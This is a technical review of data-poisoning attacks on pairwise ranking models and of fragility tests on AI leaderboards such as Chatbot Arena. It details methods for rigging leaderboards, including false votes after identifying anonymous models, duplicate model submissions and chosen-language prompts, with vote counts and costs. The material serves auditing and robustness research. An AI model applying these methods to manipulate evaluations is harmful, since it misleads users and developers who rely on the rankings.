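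"Random" can also mean different things. Yao and colleagues changed 0.1% of the comparisons in a data set with 100 items. Random flips moved the target by 14.8 places on average, compared with 14.0 for a greedy search and 14.6 for their own search method, so the results give no evidence that searching helped. The random result is surprising because flips drawn evenly from all the comparisons would mostly miss the target and push it down as often as up. The random method may have drawn from a smaller pool of comparisons that already favoured the attacker. In tests by Oyarhoseini and colleagues, by contrast, random changes barely affected the Kendall tau coefficient.

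Repeated runs matter most when the success rate is high and the number of attempts is small. If an attack succeeds in all five attempts, its true success rate could still be as low as 48%, at the 95% confidence level. With 50 successes in 50 attempts, that lower limit rises to 93%.

What varies between runs also matters. Yao and colleagues ran each method five times, which shows how much chance affects a randomised search. A greedy search that always makes the same choices gives the same answer all five times, however unusual the data set is. In their simulations, Ma and colleagues (2022) instead drew 50 different sets of comparisons from the same true scores, which tests whether an attack works beyond one sample.

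Results at a single budget can mislead. In the data set with 100 items, the greedy search moved the target by 2 places at a budget of 0.01%, 2 at 0.02%, 5 at 0.05% and 14 at 0.1%. A reader who saw only the first two figures might conclude that extra flips are useless, while one who saw only the last might expect a large shift from any small attack. Plotting the shift against the budget avoids both mistakes and shows where an attack stops gaining because the target has reached the end of the ranking.

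Ma and colleagues (2024) point out that an attack that adds comparisons over time is more likely to succeed the longer it runs. They therefore judge an attack by both the cost of generating its comparisons and the Kendall tau distance from the target ranking. A success rate that ignored this cost would favour whichever attacker was allowed to continue longest.

Papers define "vote" differently. Min and colleagues count every new comparison the attacker encounters as a vote. They note that *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* calls this an interaction and counts a vote only when the attacker believes the target is present.

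Many of these problems would be easier to resolve if studies published each attack's changes to the data and the fitted scores and standard errors before and after it. Readers could then calculate the measure they needed, using the reference ranking that suited their question.

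## Finding the few comparisons that matter most

An attacker who can edit stored results, but only a few of them, has to decide which ones to change. Suppose the attacker may change up to b comparisons and wants the refitted ranking to come as close as possible to a target ranking R*. Let x_c be 1 if the attacker changes comparison c and 0 otherwise, and let R(x) be the ranking that the victim then produces. The attacker's problem is to

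minimise d(R(x), R*), subject to Σ x_c ≤ b and x_c = 0 or 1 for every comparison c,

where d is the Kendall tau distance. Yao, Zheng and Long (2026), in *Ranking Abuse via Strategic Pairwise Data Perturbations*, treat flips as a choice of subset in this way. They released the paper in April and revised it in June under the title *Perturbation Sensitivity of Maximum-Likelihood Pairwise Ranking in Computational Decision Systems*. The same formula covers deletions.

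### Too many subsets to try

The obvious method, trying every subset, refitting each time and keeping the best, becomes impractical as the subsets grow. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, calculate that checking every way to remove 10 points from a data set of 100 would take about 200 days if each check took a millionth of a second. Checking every way to remove 11 would take about four and a half years.

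In a plain Bradley-Terry fit, votes with the same two items and the same result are interchangeable, so a search needs to check each distinct data set only once. The running example has 1,770 ways to flip two of its 60 comparisons, but they lead to only 19 different data sets. On the Chatbot Arena data, with 57,477 votes on 64 models, the 1.65 billion ways to delete two votes lead to at most 18 million different data sets. But deleting 30 votes can still lead to about 10⁸¹ different data sets, which is too many to check.

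### Is the problem really hard?

Choosing zeros and ones to minimise an objective function is a form of integer programming, which is NP-hard in general. This doesn't prove that the attacker's problem is hard, because many easy problems are also integer programmes.

In regression, Konrad and Kuschnig look for the k data points whose removal changes a single slope the most, after adjusting the data for other variables. The effect of removing a set is the pull of the removed points on the slope divided by the information the remaining points carry about it. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the best value of this ratio, uses it to score each point, and takes the k highest-scoring points. That set's ratio becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the set stops changing. The final set is provably the best, and each round takes time proportional to the number of points. A Bradley-Terry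 fit doesn't reduce to a single ratio like this, so the algorithm can't be applied to it directly.

Voting theory has a closer parallel. Under Copeland's rule, a candidate earns a point for each rival that a majority ranks below it. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) calls flipping single pairwise preferences microbribery, and gives a fast algorithm for using it to stop a chosen candidate from winning. *Nonuniform Bribery* (2007) gives a fast algorithm for making a candidate win when ties earn half a point, even if every flip has its own price. It also suggests that the problem becomes NP-complete for some other ways of scoring ties, so a small change in the rule may make the problem much harder to solve.

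The Bradley-Terry problem is also easy when every pair has the same number of comparisons, because the ranking then follows the win totals and each flip moves one win from one item to another. To make the target finish first with exactly T wins, the attacker must move as few wins as possible so that no other item has more than T, without flipping more of one item's wins over another than exist. This is a minimum-cost flow problem, like routing goods at the lowest cost over roads of limited capacity, and standard algorithms solve it quickly. Solving it for each possible T and taking the smallest answer gives the true minimum. For C in the running example, this confirms that the minimum is seven flips, made up of four of A's wins over C and three of B's.

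The problem becomes hard when comparisons carry more information than the names of two items. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study label flips in the data used to train language models on people's preferences between answers, where a list of numbers describes each answer. In the model they analyse, flipping a label shifts the gradient of the training objective by a fixed vector that doesn't depend on the current parameters. The attacker therefore has to find vectors that add up to a required total, and deciding whether any selection comes close enough is NP-hard in general. The flow method works for plain Bradley-Terry because each vector has a single +1, for the item that gains a win, and a single −1, for the item that loses one.

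None of these results solves the problem for uneven schedules, where the ranking no longer follows the win totals. Attackers and auditors use approximate searches for these schedules.

### Random, greedy and adaptive search

A random search picks b comparisons by chance and serves as a baseline. A one-shot greedy search estimates the effect of each comparison separately, usually with the influence formula, and takes the b comparisons with the largest effects. An adaptive greedy search changes the most influential comparison, refits the model and recalculates every effect before picking the next. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) proves that the adaptive greedy search finds the best pair of data points in some regressions where the effects of two points partly cancel.

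The one-shot search is already exact for one task, swapping two items by flipping comparisons when all pairs have been compared equally often. The effects of the flips on the gap in win totals then add up, so choosing the flips with the largest effects first is optimal.

Deletions can interact much more strongly. Item D from the earlier example has two wins and two losses against C and no other comparisons. The influence formula predicts that deleting one loss raises D by 0.5 relative to C, and that deleting both raises it by 1. Deleting one loss actually raises it by 0.69, or 120 Elo points, and after both deletions D's score has no upper limit.

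Because of such interactions, a search that looks at comparisons one at a time can miss the best set, a problem statisticians call masking. Adaptive search can miss it too. Konrad and Kuschnig give an example of a regression on five points in which the best set of three leaves out the single most influential point. A greedy search removes that point first and never puts it back, so it can't find the best set.

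Adaptive search also takes more computation. According to *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024), recalculating the influence estimates after each deletion multiplies the computation by the number of deletions. Deleting 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes this way takes 574 rounds. Measuring every effect exactly would take about 33 million refits, because the model would have to be refitted without each remaining vote in turn in each round.

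The objective used in a greedy search also matters. Swapping B and C in the running example takes six flips, and the first four leave the order unchanged. A search that scores flips by their effect on the Kendall tau distance has no basis for choosing those four, but one that uses the score gap makes progress at every step.

### A test in which random choice did as well as search

Yao and colleagues compared random and greedy search with their own method, the Adaptive Subset Selection Attack, a heuristic that does not guarantee the best subset. They tested four budgets, ran each method five times, and measured how far a target item moved.

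| Share of comparisons flipped | Shift with 100 candidates | Places per 0.01% of budget | Shift on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 2 places | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.02% | about 2 places | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.05% | about 5 places | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | about 14 places | 1.4 | 1 |

At the largest budget on the 100-candidate data, random choice moved the target by 14.8 places on average and the adaptive method by 14.6. This gap equals a difference of one place in one of the five runs. The adaptive method took about a second per run, greedy search a few milliseconds, and random choice even less.

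Flipping comparisons at random across the whole data set would have almost no effect. If all 100 candidates have equally many comparisons, a budget of 0.1% of all comparisons would change about one in a thousand of the target's results, some in its favor and some against. If every flip instead turned one of the target's losses into a win, the same budget would raise its win rate from 50% to 55%, or by about 35 Elo points.

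The paper does not state which comparisons the random method drew from, how many there were or how the researchers chose the target. If the pool contained only the target's losses, the model predicts the close agreement between the methods, because each flip gives the target exactly one more win and a search can improve on chance only by choosing which rivals lose a win. An intruder would then not need to fit a model or search, which would be worrying for anyone who runs a ranking. The test would also provide little evidence about the value of the adaptive method. Adding a second baseline, with flips drawn at random from all the comparisons, would separate the benefit of knowing the target from the benefit of searching.

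Ma and colleagues (2022) expected random changes to fail because such changes use no information about the target ranking. Their baseline has the same name as the one Yao and colleagues used, but the two may be different methods.

The April version of the paper made stronger claims than the June revision. Its abstract reported "a sharp phase-transition behavior" beyond a small budget and said that the new method "consistently outperforms random and greedy baselines". The revision instead describes "regime-dependent sensitivity" and says that each search method's advantage varies with the budget and the data.

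The weaker wording fits the results better. In a phase transition, ranks would barely move below some budget and move a great deal above it. On the 100-candidate data, the shift grew roughly in proportion to the budget, with some unevenness, as expected when ranks move in whole places. On the synthetic data, the only shift was one place, the smallest possible. Four budgets are also too few to locate a threshold.

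### Removing real votes

Huang and colleagues worked with deletions only, and asked how few votes would have to disappear before the set of top k models changed. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit the model and list every pair with one item inside the top k and one outside, starting with the smallest score gap.
2. For each vote, estimate how much the gap would change without it.
3. Delete the votes that most support the current order, up to the permitted share, and refit.
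4. If the order of the pair has reversed, stop. Otherwise, try the next pair.

The approximation selects which votes to delete, and refitting the model without them tests whether the order changes. Any reported reversal is therefore real, but finding none does not prove that the ranking is safe. Checking the top one and top five on about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer. The researchers did not try adaptive search because finding a smaller set of votes would only strengthen their conclusion.

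They applied the method to nine data sets, including two from sport and two in which a language model acted as the judge.

| Data set | Judge | Deletions that changed first place | Share of all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
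| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Neither human judges nor the language model consistently produced a more robust winner. The winner was more fragile with human votes on Chatbot Arena and with the language model's votes on MT-Bench.

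Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is stable because of its expert judges and carefully designed questions. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because the version judged by a language model was also among the three most stable data sets. All three rank ten items or fewer. By the earlier approximation for evenly spread comparisons, the share of flips needed to close the same score gap is about 13 times as large with MT-Bench's six models as with Chatbot Arena's 64. The shares for the two human-judged data sets differ by a factor of almost 800, so most of the difference must come from something else, probably a much wider gap at the top of MT-Bench.

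Another of their tests supports this explanation. When they removed the second-placed model from the Chatbot Arena data, changing the winner required deleting 38 votes instead of 2. When they removed the models in second to fifth place, it required deleting 63. The gaps between models also vary along the ranking. The smallest sets of deletions they found contained 2 votes for changing the top 1, 29 for the top 3, 3 for the top 5, and 1 each for the top 10 and top 20.

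### The two votes behind first place

Deleting two votes changed which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena. One voter had asked how to package Python code, and the other had asked which C++ projects would look good on a student's CV. Each preferred a much weaker model to GPT-4-0125-preview. The paper is inconsistent about whether this model or GPT-4-1106-preview originally led, but deleting a model's losses can only help it, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have risen from second place to first.

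Huang and colleagues gave both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which chose the GPT-4 answer each time, and they suggest that such votes may be outliers. That would be a poor reason to delete them, because a Bradley-Terry model gives weaker models some chance of winning, and its scores already account for occasional upsets. A website that removed surprising losses for one model but not for its rivals would itself be manipulating the ranking.

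A comparison with the results of Oyarhoseini and colleagues shows how far such counts can exceed the true minimum. On the same Chatbot Arena data, their search needed five deletions or three flips to change first place. But if deleting two losses is enough, flipping them must also be enough, because a flip deletes the loss and adds a win. For Webdev Arena they report 12 flips but 179 deletions, while Huang and colleagues needed only 18 deletions. Either the two groups prepared the data differently or the later search missed much smaller sets of comparisons.

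### Fragility without an attacker

Votes can be missing for innocent reasons, such as a user closing the page before voting or a website filtering out duplicates. If two missing votes would have changed the winner, a reader has little reason to trust the order of the top two, even if every recorded vote is honest.

Deleting comparisons at random does much less damage than deleting chosen ones. Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of each data set 100 times. The leader kept first place in every trial on eight data sets and in 77 trials on the ninth, Chatbot Arena, where 1% was about 575 votes. The Chatbot Arena result also gives a rough estimate of the leader's margin. Deleting a random 1% typically moves a score gap by about a tenth of its standard error. If only the top two models were in contention, a change of leader in 23% of trials implies that they were practically tied, with a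 gap of about 7% of a standard error.

Even a statistically significant lead can depend on a tiny share of the votes, however. Flipping one vote between two items changes the gap between their scores by about SE², where SE is the gap's standard error, so overturning a lead of z standard errors takes about z/SE flips. If 57,477 votes were spread evenly across 64 equally matched models, the standard error of a gap would be about 0.067, or 12 Elo points. About 30 flips, or 0.05% of the votes, would then overturn a lead of two standard errors, which would usually count as statistically significant. Significance tests measure how much a result would vary in a new random sample, while the deletion test measures how much it depends on a few particular votes, so a large data set can pass one and fail the other.

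Huang and colleagues also tested rankings that allow for uncertainty. Under the rule they took from LMArena, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place. Deleting 29 votes changed the group in first place on Chatbot Arena. On Search Arena it took 25 deletions, while swapping the top two models by score took 61. A model can join the leading group once its interval overlaps the leader's, which may take fewer deletions than overtaking the leader. Webdev Arena had a single clear leader, and it took 160 deletions, or 1.5% of the votes, before that model no longer held first place alone.

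## Attacks that degrade the whole ranking

An attacker who only wants to discredit a ranking can succeed with any damage to it, because they don't need to overtake a rival or reach a target order. Ma and colleagues (2021) designed two such attacks, which they call dynamic and static. Both attack a model fitted by least squares with a linear probability curve, not a Bradley-Terry model fitted by maximum likelihood. Importantly, both try to raise the model's fitting error instead of changing the order directly.

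### The least-squares victim

The victim chooses the scores that minimise the average, over all recorded comparisons, of

(1 − θ_winner + θ_loser)².

The quantity in brackets is the residual. It is 0 if the winner's score is exactly 1 higher than the loser's, and it grows as the result becomes more surprising. In the running example, the fitted scores are 0.133 for A, 0.100 for B and −0.233 for C, so the squared residual is 1.87 if C beats A, compared with 0.40 if A beats C.

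Some of what follows also applies to Bradley-Terry. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, both methods rank items by total wins, so an attack that only flips outcomes changes both rankings in the same way. The two attacks here also change the number of comparisons per pair, so the rankings can differ afterwards.

The methods differ most on very lopsided data. Suppose the better of two items always wins and ten items meet equally often. Least squares puts the top item 1.8 above the bottom one, although the model can't represent a lead greater than 1. The top item's wins over the bottom item and the runner-up each have a squared residual of 0.64. A plain Bradley-Terry fit has no finite scores on such data. The main simulations in the study use honest data with no upsets, so repeating them on plain Bradley-Terry would require changing the data or the ranking method being attacked.

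### The dynamic attack

The dynamic attacker knows the fitted scores. The attack has three steps:

1. Compute the squared residual of every possible result, including results that nobody recorded.
2. Holding the scores fixed, shift weight towards the results with large residuals until the budget runs out.
3. Give the altered data to the victim, which refits.

The attacker could repeat these steps with the new scores, but Ma and colleagues ran only one round in their tests.

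If the budget limits the sum of squared changes, the best shift changes each count in proportion to its squared residual minus the average squared residual, as long as no count falls below zero. The table shows such a shift for the running example, with each change equal to six times that difference and the totals rounded.

| Result | Honest count | Squared residual | Count after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
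| A beats B | 11 | 0.93 | 10 |
| B beats A | 9 | 1.07 | 9 |
| A beats C | 13 | 0.40 | 9 |
| C beats A | 7 | 1.87 | 12 |
| B beats C | 14 | 0.44 | 10 |
| C beats B | 6 | 1.78 | 10 |

The new order is C, B, A, a complete reversal. With a multiplier of four instead of six, the order before rounding is still A, B, C.

The sudden change follows from the squared residuals. If i leads j by d, the squared residuals of the pair's two possible results differ by (1 − d)² − (1 + d)² = −4d, so the attack moves results against the leader of each pair in proportion to the lead. When all pairs have equally many comparisons, this shrinks every score by about the same percentage. The order therefore stays the same until all the scores reach zero together, and then it reverses at once.

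An attacker who maximised the Bradley-Terry loss would also take wins from each item roughly in proportion to its score. The loss for a result is minus the logarithm of the result's probability, so the losses for a pair's two possible results differ by exactly the gap between the two items' scores.

### From votes to shares

The study first states both attacks in whole votes, with caps on the changes. This makes them integer programmes, and each contains a second optimisation because the attacker has to anticipate how the victim will fit the scores. Replacing the vote counts with fractional shares, within a χ² or Wasserstein radius, avoids this difficulty. For fixed scores, the loss is then a weighted sum of the shares, which is easy to maximise.

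The gain is speed. On a laptop, the static attack took about 0.2 seconds for 100 items and the dynamic attack about 0.06 seconds.

The relaxed problem no longer enforces the caps on votes. Ma and colleagues argue that a carefully chosen radius will keep the attack within them, but give no rule for choosing one. Both distances also favour small changes to many counts, so the method does not search for the few votes that matter most. The attacker also has to round the answer to whole votes. The age data described below has 870 possible results. If rounding up added half a vote to each on average, it would create 435 extra comparisons, about 5% of the data.

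### The static attack

The static attacker doesn't have the fitted scores. Ma and colleagues model this as a min-max problem in which the victim picks scores to minimize the loss, while the attacker picks shares q within the radius α to maximize it.

minimise over θ [ maximum over q of Σ qᵢⱼ (1 − θᵢ + θⱼ)² ]

The Wasserstein distance is useful here because it turns the inner maximum into a penalty. With N = n(n − 1) possible results and honest shares pᵢⱼ, the attacker only has to minimise

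(1/2N) Σ pᵢⱼ (1 − θᵢ + θⱼ)² + √[ (α/4N) Σ (1 − θᵢ + θⱼ)² ].

The first term is the ordinary fit to the honest data. The second counts every possible result once, whether or not anyone recorded it, and is smallest when all the scores are equal. The attacker finds the scores that minimise the sum of the two terms, then adds weight to each result in proportion to its squared residual under those scores. The attacker then rescales the shares to add up to 1 and rounds to whole votes.

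### Results

In simulations with 10, 20, 50 and 100 items, the static attack reversed the ranking almost completely at each size, with lowest Kendall tau coefficients between −0.9996 and −1. Random changes, used as a baseline, left the coefficient between 0.94 and 0.97.

The three real data sets were the human-age data, with 8,017 judgements by 94 volunteers on 30 photographs; the Dublin election data; and the sushi survey. For the sushi survey, the data under attack were a random 20% of its 221,670 comparisons, and the ranking from the full set was treated as the truth. The table gives the coefficient with the reference ranking for each data set.

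| Radius | Age, static | Age, dynamic | Dublin, static | Dublin, dynamic | Sushi, static | Sushi, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.687 | 0.687 | 0.473 | 0.473 | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.715 | −0.549 | 0.473 | 0.429 | 1 | 0.422 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.779 | −0.549 | 0.473 | 0.538 | 1 | 0.422 |
| 10⁻⁴ | −0.366 | −0.549 | 0.582 | 0.538 | 1 | 0.467 |
| 10⁻³ | −0.540 | −0.545 | −0.385 | 0.473 | −0.956 | 0.733 |
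| 10⁻² | −0.655 | 0.678 | −0.473 | 0.538 | −1 | 1 |
| 10⁻¹ | −0.172 | −0.200 | −0.473 | 0.538 | −1 | 0.778 |
| 1 | −0.485 | −0.752 | −0.033 | 0.165 | −0.733 | 0.422 |

Random changes gave 0.743 on the age data, 0.474 on the Dublin data and 1 on the sushi data.

The static attack on the sushi data shows the sudden reversal that the calculation above predicts for balanced data. The ranking is perfect at 10⁻⁴ but has 44 of its 45 pairs in the wrong order at 10⁻³. However, the study's figures for this data set are not fully consistent. A coefficient of −1 means the top item came last, which gives a reciprocal rank of 0.1, but the study lists 0.25.

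These reversals are weak evidence that the rankings are fragile, because the radii allow very large attacks. On the age data, as in the earlier example with 100 items, each radius in the table except the smallest may be large enough to reverse every comparison.

### Small attacks that improve the ranking

On the age data, the static attack at 10⁻⁵ reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs from 68 to 48 out of 435. Random changes reduced it to 56.

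About a fifth of the judgements contradicted the true ages, so a disturbance that reorders items with nearly equal scores can correct some errors by accident. Ma and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs, so the gain from random changes may be due to chance.

The static attack can improve the victim's estimates more systematically. In an exact solution of the min-max problem, the attacker's shares and the victim's scores are each the best response to the other, so refitting on the poisoned data should give the scores that minimise the penalised formula above. A fit to honest data would give the same scores if it included a penalty that pulls scores together. Statisticians add such penalties on purpose, which is called regularisation, because a mild one often makes estimates more accurate.

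### Reversals and larger radii

By the same reasoning, an exact static attack should pull the scores together but not reverse the ranking, which raises a problem for the reported reversals. Equal scores give every comparison a squared residual of 1, whatever the data. The victim can always choose equal scores, so the average squared residual at its solution cannot exceed 1. The honest data also lie within the attacker's radius, so the victim's solution must meet the same limit on those data. In the simulations, the better item won every honest comparison, so reversed scores would break the limit by giving each of those comparisons a squared residual above 1.

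The cause may lie in the published formulas. The derivation uses half of each squared residual, but the final step uses all of it, which doubles the weight the attacker adds. An earlier step replaces fourth powers with squares, which further increases the added weight for given scores. If the code followed these formulas, the attack overshot the solution and exceeded its stated radius. The poisoned data reversed the rankings, but the study's proof that the game has an equilibrium does not explain why.

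On the age data, the static attack did less damage at 10⁻¹ than at 10⁻², with coefficients of −0.172 and −0.655. Ma and colleagues explain that once false comparisons overwhelm the true ones, the data can produce an arbitrary order. The penalty helps explain this, because at a large radius it dominates the formula and pushes the scores towards equality. All squared residuals are then close to 1, so the attacker has little reason to favour one result over another. The victim receives data in which the items are nearly tied, and small remaining differences and rounding can decide the order. A random order would give a coefficient near 0, so a ranking that is less reversed can still be useless.

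### Why the better-informed attack often did worse

The dynamic attacker has more information, but the static attack reached a lower coefficient on six of the seven data sets, counting the four simulations. On the age data, the static attack reached −0.655 and the dynamic attack reached −0.752. In principle, the extra information can't make an attacker less effective, because an attacker who knows the scores can ignore them and run the static attack. The results therefore compare the two attack methods rather than the value of the extra information, and the methods' radii are in different units.

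Ma and colleagues suggest that inaccurate scores misled the dynamic attacker. They compare the radius to the strength of regularisation and describe the resulting curve as U-shaped, but in several of the data sets the coefficient rises and then falls. With 50 simulated items, it rises from −0.75 at a radius of 10⁻⁶ to 1 at 10⁻², then falls to −0.88 at a radius of 1.

The solver printed in the study's supplement may explain the rise. The attacker is supposed to maximise the loss, but this solver minimises it and doesn't flip the sign of the losses to compensate. It therefore reduces the weight of the most surprising results, which cleans the data. That would fit the perfect rankings at 10⁻² for 20 and 50 simulated items and for the sushi data.

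It does not explain the damage at the smallest radii. The solver also replaces the χ² limit with a cap on the sum of squared changes to the shares. For ten items with equally many comparisons per pair, a cap of 10⁻⁶ would allow changes totaling about 0.2% of the data. The study reports that 39 of 45 pairs were reversed in data that originally had no upsets. It also reports the same coefficient at a radius a thousand times larger. Such a small change could not have this effect, so the dynamic results are poor evidence about what an attacker gains from knowing the scores.

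### Loss as a substitute for order

An attacker who maximises the loss doesn't need to know the true ranking, and the calculation is easy for fixed scores. But the loss is a poor guide to the order, especially for an attacker with a small budget.

In the running example, flipping one A-over-B win raises the sum of squared residuals under the original scores by 0.13 and puts B first. Flipping one A-over-C win raises the sum by 1.47 but only ties A and B. An attacker trying to maximize this sum would therefore choose the second flip, even though the first changes the winner. That first flip changes the counts by 2 units in total, compared with 18 for the complete reversal in the earlier table.

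The smooth Kendall tau coefficient used by Oyarhoseini and colleagues ranks the two flips correctly. It falls to 0.47 for the A-over-B flip but only to 0.67 for the A-over-C flip.

The mismatch is greater when the victim can refit, as in the static game. If an attacker reversed every comparison, the victim could reverse its scores and fit the new data exactly as well as the old, so the ranking would be completely wrong but the loss would not rise. The min-max attacker instead looks for data that no set of scores fits well, which means data with many near-ties and cycles. This may suit someone who wants a ranking to look meaningless, but not someone who wants a confident, wrong order.

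## Tests on AI leaderboards

Someone who manipulates an AI leaderboard usually wants to raise one particular model, because a high rank brings its maker publicity, customers and investment. Researchers have studied four ways to do this: casting false votes, submitting extra models, choosing which questions to ask, and privately testing many versions of a model before publishing the best. Researchers tested false votes only offline, on copies of past voting data, so the results show how false votes affect the calculated ranking but not how many a live website would accept.

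### How an arena collects votes

On an arena leaderboard, a visitor types a question and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer, declares a tie or leaves without voting. After a vote, the website reveals the models' names, records the result and fits a Bradley-Terry model to all recorded results. On Arena, the best-known of these websites, visitors can also choose two models by name and compare them, but those votes do not count towards the ranking.

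An attacker who wants to vote for a particular model has to work out which anonymous answer came from it. Several studies have shown that attackers can do this, more reliably for some models than for others.

Fleisig and colleagues reported that the live website had about 300 models, with more than 5 million votes on its text leaderboard and about 100,000 on smaller ones such as code and search. Scores near the top are close together. Hays and colleagues noted in early 2026 that the first-placed model beat the 20th only 58% of the time. That is a lead of 56 Elo points, or an average of about 3 per place.

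The website also decides how often each model appears. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that between January and March 2025 some Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while models from the start-up Reka never exceeded 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

### Voting only on the target

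*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* adds simulated false votes to about 1.7 million real ones. The attacker recognises the target with 95% accuracy, votes for or against it, and abstains when the target seems absent. According to the abstract, altering the leaderboard takes "roughly a thousand votes".

| Move | Votes cast | Comparisons encountered |
|---|---|---|
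| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 2nd | 903 | 60,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Moving a model one place near the top of the leaderboard takes roughly a thousand votes, but two of the eight one-place moves among the top five models took more than that. Lifting the fourth-placed model to third, for example, took 1,236 votes.

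The fifth-placed model had 47,703 votes. Another 3,127 wins would add roughly 20 Elo points to its score, enough to pass four rivals. The last-placed model rose four places with only 381 extra votes, but it started with just 2,443, so its total grew by 16%, compared with 7% for the fifth-placed model.

The encounter counts hold only if every model appears about equally often. If the website showed the fifth-placed model in 34% of comparisons, the attacker would encounter it 3,127 times in about 9,200 comparisons instead of 206,000. But a model that appears more often also collects honest votes faster, which makes its score harder to move.

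The reported vote counts probably leave out the attacker's mistakes, because they match the number of times the target actually appears. The target is absent from about 98% of comparisons, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about three votes for the wrong model for every vote for the target. A real attacker with this accuracy would therefore cast several times as many votes as reported.

The study estimates that the attack would cost about $440 on a website without defences. The real cost would be higher because Chatbot Arena, as the targeted website was then called, has always had some defences.

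### Voting on every comparison

Min and colleagues argue that voting only on comparisons that include the target model is too slow. Chatbot Arena had more than 190 models at the time, so each appeared in only about 1% of comparisons. They propose voting on every comparison instead.

One test compared two ways of raising a target model's rank: voting only on comparisons that include the target, and voting on every comparison. It used about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models, with six different targets. In the easiest setting, where the attacker knew the identity of every model, the first approach raised the target by about 4 places on average after 20,000 new comparisons, and the second raised it by about 10.

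The second approach gains more places per comparison but far fewer per vote. With 129 models, a target appears in about 310 of 20,000 comparisons. When other users also voted in the test, an attacker who voted only on comparisons that included the target gained 5 places, or one for every 62 votes. An attacker who voted on all 20,000 gained 10 places, or one for every 2,000 votes. The better choice depends on whether the website makes it harder to cast votes or to view comparisons.

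According to the abstract, voting on every comparison can improve a model's rank with only "hundreds of new votes". This is plausible for a model just behind a rival, but in the main tests, moving up one place typically took more votes.

Min and colleagues then made the attacker's task harder. The table shows the average gain in places after 20,000 new comparisons.

| Condition | Target only, otherwise abstaining | Every comparison, past votes known | Every comparison, only public scores known |
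|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 votes from other users | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 100,000 votes from other users | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Target appears half as often | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Half of the comparisons unidentifiable | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Honest votes hardly weakened the attack, because they mostly confirmed the existing scores and did not cancel the false votes. Hiding the models' identities weakened it more. When the attacker could not identify the models in half of the comparisons, the method that used all the past votes lost more than half of its effect. The cruder method, which used only public scores, lost less. Min and colleagues suggest this was because it never updated its scores with votes cast on misidentified models.

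Their most realistic test was the 25-model simulation mentioned earlier, in which the attacker sometimes misidentified models. Four targets rose by about 5 places on average when the attacker knew the past votes, and by about 3 when the attacker knew only public scores. An attacker who voted only on the target raised it by less than 2 places, even with perfect recognition. One target, Vicuna-7B, rose 9 places on the ordinary leaderboard and 13 on a version that adjusts for answer length, so an adjustment meant to remove one bias can make a model easier to promote.

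### Five attacks on one dataset

In November 2026, Fleisig and colleagues compared several attacks on the same 100,000 or so public votes, which covered 55 models. They tried to promote each model in turn.

| Attack | Limit | Largest gain | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy voting | 10,000 votes | 20 places | 23 models rose more than 10 places; 8 reached the top 5 |
| Simple voting rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places | 21 models rose more than 10 places; 15 reached the top 5 |
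| Copies of another model | 10 copies | 15 places | Average best gain of 2.7 places |
| Chosen questions | 10,000 questions | 15 places | Some ranks moved after 500 questions |
| Copies, then chosen questions | Both limits above | 45 places | 9 models rose more than 10 places |

For each new comparison, the greedy attacker calculates the scores that would follow from each possible vote and picks the vote that helps the target more. Under the simple rule introduced earlier, the attacker votes for the target or, if the target is absent, for the worse answer, without calculating scores.

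The greedy method produced the largest single gain, but the simple rule brought nearly twice as many models into the top five. This is probably because voting for worse answers pulls down all the strong models at once. Under either method, a gain of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2% of the dataset.

#### Copies of another model

This is the strategic nomination described earlier, carried out with copies of an existing model. It moved one model from 19th place to 4th, but most gains were between 1 and 7 places.

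The limit of ten copies is much looser than the limit of 10,000 votes. With 100,000 votes on 55 models, the average model has about 3,600 comparisons. Each copy in the simulation duplicated all of its original's comparisons, so ten copies of an average model add about 36,000 comparisons, or 36% of the dataset, while the voting attacks added at most 10%.

The simulation repeats the chosen model's past results ten times, including any lucky wins the target had against it. Real copies of the model would collect new votes, and much of the target's advantage might disappear.

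Some of the effect seems to be real. Fleisig and colleagues removed one existing model at a time and compared the change in the other models' ranks with the effect of removing the same number of votes at random. For 38% of models, removing a single other model changed their rank more than the random removals did. Removing or including a whole model family moved some ranks by up to 4 places, which is a better guide to the influence of ordinary submissions than the 15-place record.

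#### Chosen questions

Strategic prompting raised Reka-core from 33rd place to 18th with questions in Hungarian, and Llama-3.1-8B from 38th to 23rd with questions in Croatian.

The simulation probably overstates these gains because it copied old votes instead of collecting new ones. It included any language with at least 20 comparisons, and adding 10,000 votes to a language with only 20 repeats each one about 500 times. With about 40 languages to choose from, nearly every model will have done well by chance in at least one. The study's own analysis is consistent with this, since models gained more when their best language had fewer comparisons.

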